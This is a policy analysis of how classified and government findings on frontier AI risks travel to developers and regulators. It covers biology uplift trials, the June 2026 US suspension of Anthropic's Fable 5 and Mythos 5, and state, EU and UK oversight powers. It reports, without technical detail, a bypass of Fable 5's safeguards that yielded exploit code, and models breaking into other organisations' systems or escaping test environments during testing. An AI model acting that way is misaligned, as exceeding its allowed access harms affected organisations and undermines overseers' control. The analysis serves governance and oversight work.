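That seems sensible given how little a trial of this size can establish. Both averages had a margin of 13 points. At the extremes of both margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both limits.

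Secret information would help most in setting the limits. Anthropic based them on its own analysis of the threat. An intelligence agency that knew of a group with a laboratory and trained staff but no workable plan would probably want lower limits.

Written plans also leave out the laboratory work, as Anthropic acknowledges. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work, without instruction, on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The staff marking the results didn't know which group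 a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), against five without (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that AI does not help novices. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. So few people in either group did that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. Combining the data from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

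Claude Opus 4 was one of several models that participants could choose in the trial, so the 1.42 can be loosely compared with the 2.53 that Anthropic measured on paper. The 1.42 is based on success at a task and the 2.53 on marks for a plan, but together they fit the view that AI helps more with planning than with laboratory technique. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

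A company deciding on a release in late 2026 should be careful with these results. The models are more than a year old. A real attempt would be harder than the trial, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so more skilled users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

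The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the study and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design. The board, which included national-security experts, had to authorise publication, so even for this unclassified study a private group decided whether to release the findings, much as officials do with secrets.

Trials with novices are little help in assessing CB-2, which concerns whether a model could replace a leading specialist. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that this judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026 and covered RNA sequence design. Human testing is slow and expensive, and few specialists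 are available to do it, so a company with a release date will be tempted to do less of it.

Companies can also change their thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary, Anthropic used to define CB-2 as helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now defines it by whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. If the summary is accurate, the new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model might greatly help a competent team without being able to replace world-leading specialists.

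### How a classified finding travels inside a company

Anthropic said the hardest part of building the nuclear classifier was bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company, not the technology. A similar gap can exist within the company, between a few employees with security clearances and everyone else.

Developers have published little about how they handle classified findings. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply models to the US national laboratories, it said that researchers with security clearances would advise on nuclear-security uses. The announcement shows that the company has cleared staff, but not whether they take part in release decisions. When NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it did not say who at each company would hear the results.

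The general rules for US contractors give some idea of what is possible. A company that handles classified material needs a clearance, and so does the senior manager responsible for that work. The company can formally exclude other executives and directors from access, or put the work in a separate subsidiary, so the parent company's chief executive may have no access. The government normally grants personal clearances only to US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. Export rules may also restrict who can see unclassified technical material, because they can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export.

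A finding would then probably reach people in something like these forms:

| Person | What they are likely to receive | What they can't easily do |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared employee with a need to know | The full finding, read in a secure facility | Discuss it with most colleagues |
| Engineer who builds safeguards | A list of indicators and artificial examples | Find out why an item is on the list |
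| Uncleared executive | A broad score and a cleared colleague's advice | Question the evidence behind the advice |
| Uncleared board member | The executive's account of that advice | Tell whether anything important is missing |
| Foreign employee | Unclassified material that export rules allow | Work on safeguards that depend on the rest |

By the time the finding reaches the board, it may be only one person's opinion of another person's opinion. An executive would normally test a warning by asking how many times the model succeeded, or whether a competitor's model can do the same. The cleared employee may know the answers but not be allowed to share them. The executive then has to weigh the warning by how much they trust that employee, and a junior scientist may struggle to stop a product that hundreds of colleagues have worked on.

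Executives can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance what they will do at each score level. If they decide in March that a high nuclear score will delay a release until the NNSA has approved new safeguards, nobody has to argue for the delay in June with evidence they can't show. The executives need to know roughly what the score means when they agree to this, so the agency has to give them some explanation before the test.

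Classified examples are also difficult for engineers to use when training a filter. If someone copies one onto the company's ordinary computers, security staff have to find and remove every copy. A filter trained on classified examples may itself have to be classified, and then it couldn't run on the public product. This is another reason artificial prompts were useful in the NNSA project, but they may leave out the most telling signs of a real weapons programme, because agencies are least willing to release those.

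Cleared employees may also find it hard to correct their own company's public statements. Suppose one of them reads a draft system card and knows from a classified result that a reassuring sentence in it is wrong. If they ask the card's writers to delete the sentence, the request hints at the result. They can ask the agency to approve a correction, but even an ordinary tearline request can take seven days, and the company may publish the card before the agency answers.

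## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

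Two separate findings about Anthropic's models were known in Washington that week. Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and intelligence agencies had tested a Mythos model on classified government systems. Only Amazon's report has a documented connection to the directive, though some later accounts merge the two.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners |
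| 11 June | Senator Warner mentions the classified tests at a Senate banking hearing; that evening Amazon calls administration officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
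| 14 June | Security experts publish a letter asking the government to reverse the decision |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allows selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The times on 12 June come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

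### Amazon's report on Fable 5

In April, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos. It released a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out, and justified the release by citing the filters it had added. A way around those filters therefore raised the question of how much of Mythos's hacking ability an outsider could use.

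Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to examine the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said officials had asked for feedback. If so, the report came out of an informal government review, but if Amazon acted on its own, officials heard about the problem only because a company chose to tell them.

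Anthropic's first description of the findings was milder than its later one. On 12 June, the company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known software flaws. On 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said every other model it tried could produce the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

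Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts backed it. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised the experts' letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that the bypass had enabled only defensive work, which several other models could also do. IAPP counted nearly 80 signatories, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported almost 150 by 16 June. It isn't clear how many had read Amazon's report.

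The comparison with other models suggests that the results in Amazon's report were ordinary. It does not show whether the same method, or a variation on it, would unlock abilities that only Mythos had, which officials also had to consider. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities. Finding out who was right would have required trying the method on many harder tasks, which would probably have taken days.

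### What officials and Anthropic told each other

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government hadn't objected. Anthropic also says that in the weeks before the launch it worked with the US government and UK AISI to attack the safeguards. The company's side says that in the call at 1 p.m. on 12 June it heard of a "national security threat" but got no details. That evening Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the directive didn't specify the concern.

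In the same statement, the company said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. By its own account, it didn't know whether officials were relying on anything else.

The administration says Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes Sacks accusing the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved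 to fix the problem or pause access.

Even small facts are in dispute. An official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

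Both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Anthropic argued the bypass was minor. They disagree about whether officials made a real attempt to cooperate before the 90-minute demand. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials did not. Neither side has published a record of the calls.

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting before they had proof. Anthropic had treated Mythos as too dangerous for general release, several companies had raised concerns, and a pause is easier to reverse than a cyberattack. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 for a weekend while it argued its case.

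But an immediate fix was probably impossible. Anthropic later said it had trained a new filter, and it had reviewed the evidence with the government over about two weeks. So on 12 June, "fix it or withdraw it" meant withdrawing a flagship product based on phone calls. Anthropic needed a written statement of what officials feared the bypass could make possible and what test would satisfy them.

Classification doesn't seem to explain why it had no such statement. A private company's own test results are normally outside the classification system, so officials could probably have discussed Amazon's report in writing.

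They would have had more reason for silence if they also held secret intelligence. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported concerns that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the source of the suspicion was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the matter with the company. If the suspicion influenced the decision, Anthropic was responding that Friday to only some of the reasons for it.

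Some critics suspected that the directive stemmed from the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks later, according to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which gives his denial some support. But the government made that request before GPT-5.6 launched, whereas Anthropic received an order after its models had launched.

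### The tests on classified systems

Senator Warner made his 11 June remark while arguing for stronger testing rules. *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, a Virtual Uncle blog post, quotes him at greater length, saying "thank God it was Anthropic" and warning against relying on voluntary testing by a less ethical company. The public account of the classified test is Warner's summary of a summary General Rudd gave him.

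The anonymous official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. This account is milder than Warner's but may not entirely contradict it. The official didn't rule out that Mythos exploited the flaws later, and people in computer security sometimes say "broke in" when they mean they found a workable route. But the official spoke only of "certain vulnerabilities", while Warner spoke of "almost all" classified systems. Neither account includes the number of systems, how closely the test resembled a real attack, or how much help people gave the model.

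Warner's claim changed further as other outlets repeated it. Security Affairs described the systems as the NSA's in its headline, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, whereas Warner had said "our classified systems". The article also placed his remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing, while the Associated Press placed it at the Banking Committee. Virtual Uncle criticised social media posts for announcing that the NSA had confirmed a breach, but suggested, without citing a source, that the NSA had used replicas of its networks.

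The NSA could have prevented much of this by approving a one-sentence public tearline stating whether Mythos had only found flaws or had also exploited them, without naming any systems. Instead it declined to comment, and Warner's version spread.

No reliable source links these tests to the directive. The Associated Press describes both in one article but doesn't say that one led to the other. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* recounts that The Economist reported Warner's remark in an article about the export restrictions, which may be why the connection spread. Soon afterwards, Zeljković wrote in *Anthropic AI Model Mythos breached classified US systems within hours* that the government had reportedly restricted the models after an NSA warning.

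The timing counts against a direct link. The NSA was already using Mythos in April, so the tests probably involved an earlier version than Mythos 5, and officials may have known the results for weeks. Yet by the company's account they let the 9 June release go ahead. They acted within a day of hearing from Amazon.

The results could still have made officials more alarmed by Amazon's report. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that it could make sure the government's national-security systems were "hardened enough". An official who knew that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems would have had good reason to worry about a public model built on the same technology. This is a guess, and no official has confirmed it.

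The classified results don't seem to have had a guaranteed route into the decision either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and the NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so skipping that review removed a routine opportunity for either agency to share what it knew, though they may have done so informally.

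### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

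Four days later Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use of its models, watch for and address security problems, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic also introduced a new filter, which it said blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupted more harmless programming work. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for their tests.

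The new filter fits Sacks's earlier statement that the restrictions could end once Anthropic fixed the bypass. But it may not fully explain why they ended, because Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards too, the promises of cooperation may have mattered as much as the fix. Industry criticism and fear of falling behind foreign rivals may also have contributed, but The Next Web notes that this explanation comes from commentators, not officials.

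CAISI's view of the original decision is harder to establish. When the House committee asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, elsewhere in the department. He also said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call." He may have meant that CAISI had advised a worldwide restriction, or only that CAISI does such work. If it did advise one, its favourable view of the safeguards suggests that it changed its mind after further testing. By the time of the directive, the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, so outsiders know its opinion of Anthropic's safeguards mainly from Anthropic itself.

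Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and officials something specific to argue about on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure, but officials evidently disagreed. The scale wouldn't have resolved that disagreement by itself, because what attackers can already do is partly a question for intelligence agencies.

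### What a developer can contest

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chip technology to China and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but this one was unprecedented in its breadth. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to examine the department's legal reasoning but not its evidence.

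Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

A developer could argue that the second ground didn't fit the order. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the directive covered foreigners from every country, including Britain and Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

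A broader objection, which would affect every company that sells AI over the internet, is that remote use of a model isn't an export. When someone abroad types a question into Fable 5, the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls and only the answer is sent abroad. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

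The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained about such copying. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. He considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that it could support a ban on all foreign access unless Anthropic's filters really were inadequate.

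A developer can dispute the government's legal authority without seeing secret evidence, but it would find the facts much harder to contest. Companies usually challenge a federal decision as unreasonable under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court examine whether officials had adequate reasons. The Export Control Reform Act excludes export-control decisions from that kind of review.

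Courts can still hear claims that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, but the second kind is hard to win. In 2021 a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, sued over being on the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The following year the federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, and refused to suspend the listing. A developer that proved officials had misread a test would not meet that standard, because an agency can get facts wrong while acting within its powers.

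A constitutional claim might at least get the developer some of the evidence. In Ralls, a 2014 foreign investment case, the same court held that a company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it. If that principle applied to export orders, it could cover a document like Amazon's report, but not classified intelligence about Chinese access.

No court ruled on any of these questions in the Anthropic case. The company said it disagreed with the directive but complied. Its customer Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the directive down. Legion claimed the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit, according to *Diana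 Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane.

Legion would probably have struggled to keep its case from being dismissed. In an earlier dispute over arms export licences, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a company's appeal as moot after the State Department dropped its policy of refusing the company's applications. Directives that last 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether they were lawful. The Commerce Department has not given up the power it claimed. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409.

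## What regulators in US states, the European Union and the United Kingdom can see

The Commerce Department could have asked the NSA what it knew about Anthropic's models before restricting them. A state attorney general or a European official who wants to act against the company has no comparable agency to ask. They depend mostly on what developers report and governments publish.

### US states

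Three states have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is almost identical to California's and New York's.

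For California, the table draws on summaries by Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum (*California’s SB 53*). For New York, it draws on the summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For Illinois, it draws on summaries by Cooley (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026) and Skadden (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| State | Who receives the reports | Deadline for a serious incident | What else the state gets |
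|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Confidential summaries of the risks from a developer's own use of its models |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Developers' safety and security reports |
| Illinois | The state's emergency-management and homeland-security agency; the attorney general also gets incident reports | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months; from 2028, a redacted copy of a yearly independent audit |

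Very little of what regulators can see is about misuse. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before it became law defines a critical safety incident mostly as harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model. A laboratory result showing that a model could help make a nerve agent does not count as an incident. The confidential summaries don't fill this gap, because they cover risks from the developer's own use of the model.

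The definition of catastrophic risk also covers fewer cyberattacks than it appears to. It includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only if the model carries them out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It therefore seems to exclude a criminal directing a model step by step through a bank's network, which is one of the uses a government would most want to learn about from a hacking benchmark.

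State officials therefore learn about misuse mainly from the transparency report that a developer publishes with each new model. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Officials see the report when the public does, and under the Illinois bill the developer can publish it as late as the day of release.

#### Whether a classified finding can reach a state

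None of the three laws appears to give a state a way to receive classified federal information. In the other direction, California can send incident reports to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the Illinois bill allows the same. In any case, a state legislature couldn't order the NSA to reply.

A state might still learn that a secret finding exists. Under the Illinois bill, a developer can cut material from a published document to protect national security or comply with federal law, but it must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. If a developer disclosed that it had removed "the results of a government evaluation", a regulator could at least ask the federal government about those results.

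The auditors won't help regulators much. They can see unredacted versions of what a developer publishes, though the developer can make them read on its premises and forbid notes. A private auditor without a clearance can't read a classified result at all, and the state then gets a redacted version of the audit. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original bill went further by giving the attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety protocols, but the final law sends developers' reports to the new office instead.

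Secrecy could also weaken the ban on misleading statements. Illinois' bill forbids developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An uncleared executive who signs a report that a cleared colleague knows is wrong would have a good defence, and the attorney general would probably never learn that the report was wrong. The bill protects employees who report dangers to the state from employer retaliation, but it can't protect them from federal prosecution if what they report is classified.

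Some state officials already have clearances. Under a 2010 executive order, the Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for state and local officials, usually at the Secret level, and a governor can receive classified information without a background investigation. Many states also run "fusion centers", where state and federal analysts share threat information, often with a secure connection to Secret-level networks. California and Illinois chose emergency-management agencies to receive their reports, so some people there, or in offices they work with closely, probably hold clearances. New York chose its financial regulator, where fewer people are likely to hold them.

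Even if a federal agency chose to share a finding, an emergency manager in Illinois who read it couldn't pass it to the attorney general's lawyers, who bring the cases for penalties. I think clearances would help states more in managing emergencies than in regulating developers. An official who learns that a model can disable a certain kind of water-plant controller can press the state's utilities to replace those controllers without giving the full reason, but can't fine a developer that way.

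The penalties are also modest. The Illinois bill caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill also lets a developer comply by following equivalent federal rules that the state agency has designated. Those rules must require independent audits and incident reports. The federal testing framework under Executive Order 14409 would be a poor candidate for designation, because the state can't read it to check whether it requires them.

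### The European Union

The European Commission has much stronger powers than any American state. Its AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). During an investigation, it can interview a company's staff, according to Fortune (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

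Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of meeting the Act's requirements, send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. They must attach any available reports by outside evaluators. British findings could reach the AI Office this way if UK AISI gave a developer a written report and its terms allowed the developer to share it. A developer could not lawfully send classified American findings to a foreign government without permission, and it may never have received them.

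#### What developers have told the Commission

The Commission has struggled to get complete information even about incidents that nobody classified. In August it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), after several incidents in which models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

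According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because companies don't always know what their own agents are doing, a reporting failure that security clearances would not fix.

Whether the AI Act covers such incidents is also disputed. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think it doesn't apply for that reason. But a Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Governments do much of their most sensitive testing before release, so if the experts are right, the AI Office might have to wait until a model is on sale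 in Europe before it could demand records of what went wrong in testing.

The European Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission said it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

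Even with complete documents, the Office might miss judgments that developers made in their testing. Martino Lena points out that developers decide for themselves what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. A classified finding would be valuable partly because its testers made those choices independently of the developer.

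#### The rules on secrets

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act leaves national security to the member states. A chatbot sold to the public is still covered by the Act if a spy agency also uses it. But if French or German intelligence officers test that chatbot and find that it can help build a weapon, the Act doesn't entitle the Commission's AI Office to see the result. The EU treaties also let a member state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The Commission can therefore have trouble getting secret findings from member states, and even more trouble getting them from the United States.

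Article 78 of the Act protects secrets that officials already hold. Its only provision on clearances covers files on certain high-risk AI systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities develop themselves. Those files stay on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the appropriate clearance under European Union rules may see them. This is a workable way to let a civilian regulator read a secret file, but it applies only to national inspectors and these authorities' systems, and gives the AI Office no similar right to see tests of general-purpose models. Under Recital 167, an explanatory passage attached to the Act, everyone who applies the Act should protect "the integrity of classified information".

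The Commission has rules for handling any classified finding it received. Its 2015 security decision sets four levels, from Restricted to Top Secret. Officials need a clearance for the upper three, with vetting by their home country. For Restricted material, they need only a briefing and a need to know. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, so the NSA could lawfully send the AI Office a report if the right officials approved. But the United States has no level equivalent to Restricted, so only vetted staff could see even the lowest level of American classified information. The agreement also doesn't oblige either side to send anything.

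The EU can't easily make up for this with its own tests. It has no equivalent of the NSA or the American weapons laboratories, and its intelligence analysts rely heavily on what member states choose to contribute. According to the Commission's action plan, most of the leading outside evaluators of AI models are based elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announces a European evaluation capacity that should start work in 2027. It must cover cybersecurity, and the plan also mentions biotechnology. As described, the plan doesn't give the new evaluators access to intelligence about attackers, the part of an assessment that testing can't supply.

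#### How Europe got access to Mythos

The EU spent much of 2026 trying to get access to Mythos itself. In April, The Decoder reported that UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview, the first version, and published an assessment. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had talked to Anthropic but couldn't test the model. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) reported that by early May Anthropic had briefed Commission officials on the model's cyber capabilities. The Commission still had only that briefing. It had asked for access for weeks without success, as The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported, while OpenAI was offering the AI Office a cyber model of its own.

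A Commission spokesperson then said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed", according to IAPP. Around the start of June, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to its programme for selected partners (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). Agence Europe reported that they still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

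The American directive of 12 June then barred foreigners from Mythos 5. The think tank CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) listed ENISA among the organisations that had received Mythos, but this seems to have been premature. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

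ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence. ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA is testing, so outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards are on.

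ENISA also can't fine anyone. The Commission's plan treats testing a model for use in cyber defence and assessing its risks under the AI Act as different jobs that require different skills. ENISA could presumably tell the AI Office about alarming findings, but its tests aren't designed to support a legal case.

No public document shows that the United States gave the Commission its classified results on Mythos. If the United States didn't share them, the best independent evidence available to the Commission in the spring was probably the assessment on UK AISI's website.

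### The United Kingdom

UK AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, but it works closely with the security services. In February 2025 ministers renamed it and focused it more on security. They said it would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The government also set up a team in the institute to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. A threat analyst can therefore help design a test whose results the institute later publishes.

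The institute's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview was unusually concrete. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. According to CEPS, it also completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. Ten attempts is a small sample, so if each was independent, the true success rate for the simulated attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Readers can calculate this range because the institute published the number of attempts, but they can't do the same for Senator Warner's "almost all".

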